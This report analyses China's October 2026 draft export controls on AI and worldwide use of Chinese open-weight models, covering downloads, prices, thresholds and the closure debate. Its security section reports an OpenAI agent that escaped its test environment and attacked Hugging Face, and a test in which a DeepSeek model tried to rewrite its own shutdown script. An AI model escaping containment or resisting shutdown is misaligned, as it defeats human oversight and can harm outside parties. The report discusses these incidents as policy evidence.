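# China's October 2026 draft AI export controls and the world's use of open-weight Chinese models

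## Chinese open-weight models and who uses them

Chinese open-weight models are AI models that companies in China train and publish online for anyone to download. Most are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Since the summer of 2025 they have had more downloads than any other country's open models, and start-ups, software teams and research institutions around the world build on them. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover some of these models.

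### What it means to hold the weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the finished weights contain what the model has learned. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), so that customers receive answers but not the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way, as closed models. An open-weight developer instead publishes the weights as files, usually on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models.

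Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can run it on hardware they own or rent. This is called self-hosting, and it keeps the user's data away from the developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, such as a bank's correspondence or medical notes, to make it better at a particular job. Researchers can inspect what happens inside the model as it runs, and companies can build it into products they sell, within the limits of the licence. Many people who use open-weight models never download the files. Instead, they use hosting companies that download the weights and sell API access, often in competition with the developer. This lets customers use a Chinese model without sending anything to China.

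People who download a model's weights can keep using it after the developer withdraws it from its API. When DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026, it retired the older V4-Flash from its API and announced that all requests for the larger V4-Pro would go to the new model from 14 September, which gave API customers four days to adjust. Anyone who had downloaded the V4 weights could keep running them indefinitely. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that neither a developer nor a government can recall an open model once it is published. Export controls can therefore affect only the models that foreigners don't already have.

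Many people, including Chinese officials, call these models open source. In software, that term means that anyone may read, change and share the source code. For a language model, the equivalent would include the training data and training code, which developers seldom publish. Without them, nobody can rebuild the model or know fully what went into it. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) prefer "open-weight" as the more precise term because they count any model with published weights, regardless of its licence or what else its developer has disclosed.

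### The main developers

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters. It uses only a small part of them on any given piece of text, 8 billion when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. The total determines how much memory a host needs, and the active part largely determines how much computation each answer takes. DeepSeek publishes the weights under the MIT licence, a standard and very permissive licence that lets businesses use them commercially (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, has the same licence.

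Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the much larger Kimi models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence instead of a standard one. In a statement carried by 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot allowed free use of the preceding model, K3, inside a company and inside products for end users. It referred everyone else to the licence text, so a hosting company that wants to resell access to the model would need to read that text closely.

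Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes its Qwen models in many sizes. The smallest in the Qwen3 series has 0.6 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. The Qwen3.5 series, released in February 2026, goes up to 397 billion. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It designed the open GLM-5.2 for coding agents, which are programs that carry out long software tasks with little supervision. MiniMax is the least known of the five outside China, though Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) placed its M3.1-Flash among the most heavily used models of late October. Tencent and Xiaomi also publish popular models.

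How far these models trail the best closed ones depends on the test and who ran it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7 percent for its own Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison covers only models on sale in October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, ranked K3.1 Pro fourth of 215 models, according to TrustList's software directory page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Franzen found that early outside tests of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash pointed to a lower price for a given level of performance, not a clear lead in ability.

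The gap has been wider in hacking. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a joint US and British government analysis that rated the offensive cyber capabilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind. That analysis dates from July, and Moonshot's newer model solved 81 percent of the company's in-house exploitation tasks, compared with 33.3 percent for K3. Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from the training data before release. A version without those cuts reached 90.5 percent, so part of the remaining gap is deliberate.

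Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American open models on public benchmarks in late 2024 and still led in early 2026.

### How much the world uses them

Lambert and Brand also made the most careful count of downloads, following about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41 percent, the largest of any country. The Decoder reported a Stanford analysis that put the Chinese share at only 17.1 percent for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American share of 15.8 percent. The periods overlap, so growth alone probably does not explain the difference. Hugging Face and Stanford likely counted different sets of models.

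Download counts don't measure how widely a model is used. Lambert and Brand count every request to the server that holds a model's files. An automated software test that fetches the same small model each night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a model once and runs it for ten thousand employees adds one. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users download from other sites.

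Small models, those with under 10 billion parameters, made up about three quarters of the downloads in the study. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026), or about 500 million a month, whereas Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for February.

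The largest models matter more in a debate about export controls because the draft singles them out. They have fewer downloads than smaller models, but the Chinese position among them is stronger. Eight of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters in May 2026 were Chinese, with DeepSeek's R1 first at 24.8 million downloads. The other two were versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

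Derivatives, the fine-tuned versions that users upload back to Hugging Face, come closer to measuring dependence because adapting a model takes work. Chinese models were the base for 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10 percent in November 2023. This count includes abandoned experiments and misses versions that companies keep private.

Another set of figures comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers one API for many companies' models and passes each request on to a host. It measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the service handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Of these, 111 trillion went to the six Chinese models among the nine most used, and 19 trillion went to the three American models in that group.

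Open-weight models from all countries took 78 percent of tokens in late November, up from 31 percent a year before, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reported that in software implementation, the type of work on which customers spend most, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 22 percent of the money and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent. Agents account for much of the gap between token use and spending. They generated 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, and they send a model the same files and instructions again at every step, so a cheap model doing repetitive work uses a huge number of tokens for little money.

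OpenRouter also attracts developers who want to compare options. Its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google or run models on their own machines. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese models now account for the majority of global AI workloads, but none of these figures support so broad a claim. On Vercel, another developer platform, open models from all countries handled just under a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

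### Why users choose them

Most users choose these models mainly for their price. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash off-peak and $1.20 at peak hours, while Moonshot charges $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Opus models cost $25 and its most expensive model cost $50. For agents, the price of rereading text matters even more. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million tokens for text still cached from an earlier request, a fiftieth of its price for new input.

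Companies have organised their purchasing around such differences. 龙 cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS, which found that about 60 percent of businesses had put some limit on AI spending. A common method is to route each task to the cheapest model that can do it, so that difficult reasoning and critical code go to an expensive closed model and simple work goes to a cheap one, often Chinese. This would produce the split between tokens and spending that OpenRouter records. It also means that many users of Chinese models are customers of American companies too. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said in July that US companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones.

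The other common reason is control. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a technology company should not outsource its core abilities to an API that it cannot inspect or control. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the DeepSeek episode of September supports his argument, which applies to Chinese APIs as much as to American ones. Webster estimates, however, that self-hosting the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware, which makes a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro too expensive for most start-ups and university laboratories to run themselves. These groups use a hosting company or fine-tune a smaller model, for which Alibaba's range of sizes is hard to match.

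Some users also want an alternative to American suppliers. US companies do release some popular open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, more than any other model between 100 and 250 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron models are also widely used. Webster's claim that US companies keep even their trailing models closed while China appears to share its best is therefore a little too strong. But above 250 billion parameters, developers who want current open weights will mostly find Chinese ones, so they depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish.

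### The October announcement

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Restricted technologies need a licence to leave the country. The ministries took comments until 15 November and ordered exporters of the listed technologies to register in the meantime. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke described a fear that Beijing would cut off tools that start-ups and research institutions had come to depend on. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought the reaction overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies. But they noted that many specialists in geopolitics took the proposal seriously as a framework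 the government could use later. The dispute is over whether Chinese developers will remain free to publish the weights of their best new models.

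## What the draft says about releasing model weights

On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed a revision of the catalogue, which binds nobody until they adopt it, and issued an order to register exports, which took effect the same day. News coverage often blurred this difference, using words that do not fit the rules now in force. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, calls the package an "AI ban", and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) refers to two companies' registrations as an "approval".

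The official text is *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, from MOFCOM (商务部) and the science ministry (科技部). One annex lists the technologies with their technical limits, and another is the registration form. The same afternoon, MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) published a spokesperson's answers to reporters, which cover several questions about open release that the body of the announcement doesn't address.

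### A draft catalogue and a registration duty

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries asked for comments on the scope of the entries, the technical limits and the planned exemptions, so any of the numbers below could still change.

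No final catalogue appears to have come out by early December 2026. These revisions can take months, so this isn't a sign of hesitation. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes an earlier revision that MOFCOM released for comment on 2 January 2025 and then adopted. It took effect that July.

Interim registration runs until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before the export, exporters must register the sender and recipient, the destination country, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal on a MOFCOM website. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also need registration. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the full copy of the spokesperson's answers in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

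Registration is weaker than a licence because the body of the announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds on which MOFCOM could reject a registration. MOFCOM said the purpose is to learn what companies want to export, improve its management and guard against risks. The duty to register also covers every technology in the annex, including those the ministries intend to prohibit. Read literally, the announcement would let a company register one of these and send it abroad before the prohibition takes effect. Few companies would try, since Chinese laws on state secrets and data still apply and they would have to tell MOFCOM what they were doing.

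### Models trained on sensitive data

The draft would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restrict the export of those trained on its "important data". Both terms come from Chinese data law. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data is a lower and much wider class of data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) translates the term for core data as "national key sensitive data", which obscures the term's legal definition.

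These entries apply regardless of a model's size or ability. They could restrict a small model that a hospital group trained on health records, but not a much larger one trained on public web pages. The entry for important data has an exception for trace use, which developers need because a training set of trillions of words from the web may well contain a few documents that some Chinese authority classes as important. But the draft gives no figure for how much counts as a trace, so a developer can't be sure that it qualifies.

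It would also be hard for anyone outside the company to check, because most training data is unpublished. MOFCOM would have to either rely on developers' declarations or ask to see the data.

### The three frontier thresholds

A model trained on ordinary data becomes restricted if it meets any one of three tests. According to 荣, these are at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, and a capability ranking in the global top ten at the time of export.

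The figure of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, as the level above which developers had to report to the government. The 10²⁶ threshold is probably the loosest of the Chinese tests at present.

There is a standard estimate for training computation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more happen when the training software works out how to adjust the weights.

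Moonshot published both figures for Kimi K2, its large model of July 2025, which has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

This is about 3% of the threshold. Kimi K2 had a trillion total parameters and was among the largest open-weight models of its time.

No training token count is public for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 104 billion active parameters. By the formula, the model would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2, to reach 10²⁶ operations. 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives a more ordinary figure of 36 trillion tokens for the pretraining of Sea-Lion v4, a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Moonshot used that many for K3.1 Pro, pretraining took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold.

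The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. This stage now takes a lot of computation. Assuming 36 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning would have to use about three and a half times as much computation as pretraining to bring K3.1 Pro to the threshold. Published figures don't rule this out, and whether the draft counts reinforcement learning will matter more as developers use more computation for it.

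The size test is much easier to meet. 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model at the time. 荣 also puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion. These figures are total parameters, and the test only makes sense if it counts total parameters too, because K3.1 Pro's active parameters would be far below the limit.

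A mixture-of-experts model can meet the size test without meeting the computation test, because it uses only some of its parameters on each token. If a model used all of its 2 trillion parameters on every token, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after only 8.3 trillion tokens, so any serious training run would meet both tests. K3.1 Pro uses about 4 percent of its parameters at a time, and a 2-trillion-parameter model with the same proportion would need well over 200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Chinese developers have favoured this design partly because it saves computation, which also makes it easier for them to stay under the computation test than the size test.

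A developer can avoid the size test by building a smaller model, but that model can still meet the ranking test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but Rong counts it among the global top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis ranks fourth, meets two of the tests.

The ranking test also works differently over time. A fixed limit on size or computation covers more models as the industry grows, until the ministry raises it, and MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. The ranking always has ten places, so any Chinese model that is among the world's ten best when its developer wants to export it will be restricted, however small and cheap good models become. Those are the models that users abroad want most. The test would restrict no Chinese models only if foreign ones filled all ten places.

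Since the ranking applies at the time of export, a model can also drop out of the restricted class without any change in the rules. A developer whose 500-billion-parameter model ranks ninth could wait a few months for newer models to push it down to eleventh, then export it freely. New models come out so quickly that the wait might be short, though the developer would lose most of the attention that a release brings.

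Whether a model meets the test can depend on which ranking MOFCOM would use. Rankings based on exams, coding tasks or human votes order models differently. Some count each version of a model separately, so one company can take several of the ten places, while others list only each company's best model. An exporter whose model is near the cutoff can't apply the test with confidence until the ministries name a ranking.

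### The agent and cyber entries

An open-weight model could also come under the entries for agents. According to 荣, the draft restricts an agent technology that meets any one of three sets of figures:

- For planning, it can break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing up the task and 90 percent success on the steps.
- For teamwork, it can run at least 60 agents at once that agree 85 percent of the time and take no more than twice as long as a single agent.
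- For tool use, it can work with at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeed equally often when a task needs three or more of them together.

A separate set of conditions, all of which an agent must meet, concerns fast decisions in changing situations. One condition is beating 90 percent of humans on standard games. 荣 links these conditions to military use and to the software game companies have built to play against professionals. The draft goes further for agents made mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, and would prohibit their export if they also reach the high-performance limits.

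荣 expects the restrictions to affect agent frameworks, the software that runs a model through a long task, from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. But in current systems the ability to plan and choose tools lies largely in the weights. If MOFCOM treated a model's own planning skill as an agent technology, the entry could cover models well below the frontier thresholds, including many that developers now train for coding. Developers couldn't tell from the percentages alone whether a model was covered. They would also need to know which tasks to measure, because a model that succeeds on 90 percent of easy steps may fail on most hard ones.

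The cyber entries raise a similar problem with higher stakes. The draft would prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The prohibition clearly covers a tool built to write viruses. But a strong general-purpose coding model can do some of the same work if its safeguards fail, and exporters cannot get a licence for a prohibited technology. The ministries probably do not mean to ban the export of every good coding model, since they also propose an easy route for open release. MOFCOM says that most entries come with specific technical limits, and a precise limit in the malicious-code entry would remove most of the doubt.

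The remaining AI entries matter little for published weights. They include chip design and the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards.

### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's general test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The test depends on the technology and not on the nationality of the people who use it. 商务部、科技部 list four situations in which an exporter has to register:

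- It transfers ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
- It authorises the use abroad of a technology held in China, for example under a licence.
- The owner of the technology, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party, as when a foreign company buys a Chinese start-up.
- MOFCOM explicitly requires registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

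Publishing weights on Hugging Face is not named on this list, but it fits best under the authorisation of use abroad, because an open licence lets anyone in the world use the model. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have read it this way. According to ChinaTechNews.com, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that both companies had registered for open release and for licensing overseas.

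The form is a poor fit for such a release because it requires the recipient, destination, use and price. A developer that publishes weights charges nothing and doesn't know who will download them, where they live or what they will do with them. MOFCOM could treat open releases separately by using its power to require registration in other cases.

The MOFCOM spokesperson's answers imply that weights count as a technology, at least for large models. The spokesperson treats installing a restricted model on servers abroad as a technology export, and such an installation consists mainly of copying the weights. This rules out exempting the weights of these models as products, although MOFCOM says that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls, and a finished model is in some sense a product of the technology used to train it.

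China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) does not treat service access as a technology export, so a Chinese company may offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app, a website or hosted software. The draft therefore does not cover the cheap Chinese APIs that many developers use. Early reports, such as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), also noted the distinction between service access and technology exports.

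MOFCOM also leaves "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device unregulated. This is odd, because running a model on a phone abroad means sending its weights out of the country. The likely reason is that a model small enough for a phone contains little that the ministries want to protect. But a large model can be compressed to fit on an expensive desktop computer, and it is unclear whether that would count as lightweight.

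Deploying a model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad is a technology export, so the company needs a licence if the model is restricted. But MOFCOM says the simplified procedure may apply because the risk is fairly easy to control. The company still holds the weights, and foreign customers can use the model only through its service.

### Old weights and new releases

Two provisions protect open release at different stages. The public-domain exclusion, in the announcement itself, exempts technology that has already become public through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. "Public domain" here means publicly available, rather than having no owner, as in copyright. 荣 applies the exclusion to the open version of Kimi K3, even though Moonshot publishes it under its own licence.

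The exclusion applies only to weights that are "already" public, so it can't cover a developer's first upload. It takes effect once anyone can download the files. After that, users and hosting companies can copy the model without Chinese permission, and the developer can put the same files on another site.

A developer probably couldn't avoid the rules by publishing weights first on a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, then arguing that they were already public when it uploaded them to Hugging Face. That argument fails if publication anywhere on the open internet counts as the export. The ministries seem to take that view, since they would have no reason to offer a licence for open-sourcing if it didn't require one.

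That licence is the second provision. MOFCOM says "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures" will apply when companies make AI technologies open source, so they can "basically" export once they file. The same treatment would apply to computing centres Chinese companies build and run abroad, chips they have manufactured abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. MOFCOM also promises further help for exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

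The release of a new restricted model depends entirely on the automatic licence, which has less support in the text than the public-domain exclusion. The body of the announcement mentions automatic licences only for biomedicine, where they would apply to licensing deals that don't transfer ownership. For AI, the body contains the public-domain exclusion and refers readers to the annex for policy details. The promise of export upon filing comes from the spokesperson.

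It is also unclear how automatic the licence would be. Chinese law has long used automatic licences in goods trade, mainly to track what crosses the border, and MOFCOM must grant one to anyone who applies properly. It hasn't said that it would have to do the same for AI technology. The word "basically" leaves room for exceptions, and the spokesperson gave no deadline for an answer and no list of reasons for refusal. A three-week wait would disrupt a developer's launch plans far more than an automatic answer within minutes.

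The largest uncertainty is whether a developer can release a model trained on important data simply by filing a form. Read literally, MOFCOM's wording allows it, because it covers open-sourcing AI technologies in general and makes no exception for these models. But language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and a release can't be undone. If the ministries restrict these models to keep the data from leaking, it would be strange to require only a form. They might, however, expect developers to protect the data before release, or rely on separate data laws to stop the dangerous cases. The final catalogue could settle the question.

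Models trained on core data are a simpler case. They would be prohibited, and a licence of any kind applies only to restricted technology.

### Six cases

The table shows how both sets of rules apply in six situations, assuming that the developer used no core or important data and that the agent and cyber entries don't apply.

| Case | Interim registration, in force now | The catalogue as drafted |
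|---|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Not needed | Outside the controls |
| New mid-sized model, outside the top ten | Not needed | Free to export |
| New model above 2 trillion parameters, published openly | Needed before release | Restricted, automatic licence |
| Small model with very high call volume | Not needed | Free to export |
| Restricted model privately licensed for a foreign firm's servers | Needed before transfer | Restricted, ordinary licence |
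| Use from abroad through an API | Not needed | Outside the controls |

Under the Chinese export rules, a company that already runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3 on its own machines can keep using the weights, fine-tune them and move them to another country without taking any further steps. An improved version is a new, unpublished set of weights, so it has to pass the tests again. The exclusion doesn't cover unpublished know-how either. If the company hired DeepSeek's engineers to supply their private training methods along with the public model, those methods could still be a controlled export.

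Suppose a developer trains a mid-sized model with 120 billion parameters, all active, on 36 trillion tokens. Training takes about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold, and the model is a seventeenth of the size limit. The developer could release the weights without a licence unless the model ranked in the top ten, in which case it would need the automatic licence. A model this size could rank that high, since good models keep getting smaller. The models under 10 billion parameters that account for most downloads are even further below the limits, at less than 1/200 of the size limit.

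On 21 November, with interim registration in force, 人民日报 reported that Moonshot had recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. Once the ministries adopt the catalogue, releasing a similar model would also require a licence. The developer would then need the ministry's permission rather than only having to inform it, even if the ministry granted permission immediately.

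How heavily a model is used does not affect whether it is restricted. The computation test counts only the operations used to train a model, and the ranking test measures capability rather than popularity. If the computation test also counted the operations a model performs for customers, even small models could reach the threshold. Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion active parameters that handled that much traffic every week would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 42 weeks.

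The draft treats private licensing of model weights less favourably than open release or hosting on the developer's own cloud. If a foreign bank wants to run an unpublished model of 2.5 trillion parameters on its own servers, the developer now has to register. Under the catalogue it would need an ordinary licence, and China's regulations on technology trade give the ministries 30 working days to decide on one. Neither of the obvious routes to an automatic licence applies, because the arrangement isn't open source and the servers don't belong to the developer. MOFCOM gives the developer's own cloud as one example of a controllable situation, so the developer might argue that a sealed machine that only its own staff can open carries as little risk. Otherwise, it could publish the weights for everyone under an automatic licence, and the bank could download them the same day.

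API use needs no licence, even when the model is restricted, and the customer has nothing to register. A developer that answers foreign requests from a data centre in China sends no weights across the border. If it moves the service to Singapore for faster responses, it first has to send the weights there, and for a restricted model that transfer is a technology export. An automatic licence is available if the developer uses its own cloud.

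## The view that Beijing is closing its most capable models

Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that China's most powerful models were "unlikely to remain freely downloadable". The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published the essay, *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, on 1 October, two weeks before the ministries published the draft. The prediction concerns only the strongest models, and Beijing could close those while leaving alone the small ones that make up most downloads.

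Other observers had expected something similar. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July surprised Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, because Beijing still let a company publish the weights of such a capable model. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, responded to the draft with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. The think tank wrote in its summary that the draft "signaled a potential shift" in Beijing's long embrace of open models, a more cautious claim than Fedasiuk's.

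Those who think Beijing is closing its most capable models argue that these models have become matters of national security. Anyone who downloads open weights, including China's adversaries, gets whatever dangerous abilities the model has, above all in hacking. On this view, a government that recognises the danger will restrict release, and the draft controls would give Beijing a legal way to do so. Several analysts had made parts of this argument by the summer, though some expected a milder outcome than closure.

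### The talks of summer 2026

The best evidence that Beijing has considered closing its most capable models comes from news reports in July. On 7 July, Reuters reported that MOFCOM, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other authorities had spent a month discussing with AI companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The companies included Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to the summary of the report in *China May Be Putting an Export Gate on Its Most Powerful AI* (2026), the talks covered both closed and open-weight models, and any limits might apply only to future ones. It was unclear whether or when any measures would take effect, and neither the ministries nor the companies had confirmed the talks.

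According to The Wire China (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The Financial Times also reported on the talks, and the Trivium China Podcast discussed its report that month. MOFCOM was considering limits on sending training data and model weights abroad, and perhaps on having foreign factories make chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Li (2026) listed the same three subjects (weights, training data and chip designs) in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* on 22 July.

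The draft makes these reports more believable because it covers weights, chip design and models trained on sensitive data. But it is milder than the options in the reports. The ministries did not restrict service access, even though the talks had reportedly covered closed models. They also proposed an automatic licence for open release, although officials had apparently been considering a ban three months earlier.

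When Fedasiuk wrote, the July reports had already made controls look likely. The draft that appeared two weeks later is therefore weak evidence for the rest of the prediction, that the strongest models will stop being downloadable.

### The security case

Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the podcast that open models pose two security risks for China because nobody can recall published weights. Attackers, Chinese or foreign, could use a Chinese model against China's own critical infrastructure. They could also use it against another country, and other governments would then blame China for releasing it.

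Schaefer also described an incident from that month in which an OpenAI agent system, being tested with lowered safeguards, broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, which lacked such barriers and so would help an attacker just as much.

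In a test by the safety group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This gives a rough idea of how much a provider's safeguards can matter. People who download the weights have to build their own. The test did not involve hacking, but it supports the broader point in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall) that open weights expose the limits of safeguards that a developer controls.

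Some Chinese scholars want the state to restrict open-source releases. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li, whose research is supported by a major national social science fund, for a list of models that developers may not open-source. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion would cover a great many models if applied literally, since good coding models can find vulnerabilities.

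A senior engineer at Z.ai raised a serious objection to the security case, telling Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, the only country with enough, already has stronger models. This is convincing as it applies to the American government, but less so for criminals, who may need only a few copies of a model for a damaging attack and can rent the hardware. The argument also depends on American models staying ahead.

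Export controls also don't directly address misuse inside China, where an attacker can use a model that was never exported. A government worried about domestic misuse would want to limit publication at home as well. Refusing an export licence might have that effect, because a developer cannot put weights on the open internet for Chinese users alone. The developer could still give the weights to selected Chinese customers. Cheung and Wang expect something like this for the most sensitive models, which they think Beijing would confine to domestic use.

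Beijing may also want to protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors. Schaefer says that Meta's deal for the AI start-up Manus made regulators look for ways to stop valuable technology from leaving China, and that they don't yet know what a foreign company could extract from open weights. Chinese developers probably do have technology worth protecting. In an earlier essay, Fedasiuk argued that they do serious engineering of their own, and that distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains less of their progress than many in Washington believe. But published weights reveal only part of that work, because a competitor can adapt the finished model without learning how its developer prepared the data or ran the training. If know-how were the main concern, controls on training methods and on the sale of companies would protect it better than controls on weights.

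### From concern to restriction

Even if Chinese officials accept the security case, they may not act on it. Webster notes that people have predicted a forced closure since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but that open releases have continued. The state could have stopped them, but in Webster's reading it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of K3 on 27 July, twenty days after the Reuters report. By then, the government had been discussing limits for at least a month and a half.

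Supporters of the closure view can answer that these models were not yet dangerous enough. The joint US and British analysis of July rated recent Chinese models significantly behind the best at hacking, so Beijing could have tolerated them and still restrict a stronger successor. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in early July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing the gap. The Wire China argues more generally that openness and security become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

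That answer is reasonable, but it turns the view into a forecast about models that don't exist yet. It also assumes that withholding weights is the only remedy. Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it, as Moonshot did by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If officials think such measures work well enough, they can permit more capable open models without ignoring the risk.

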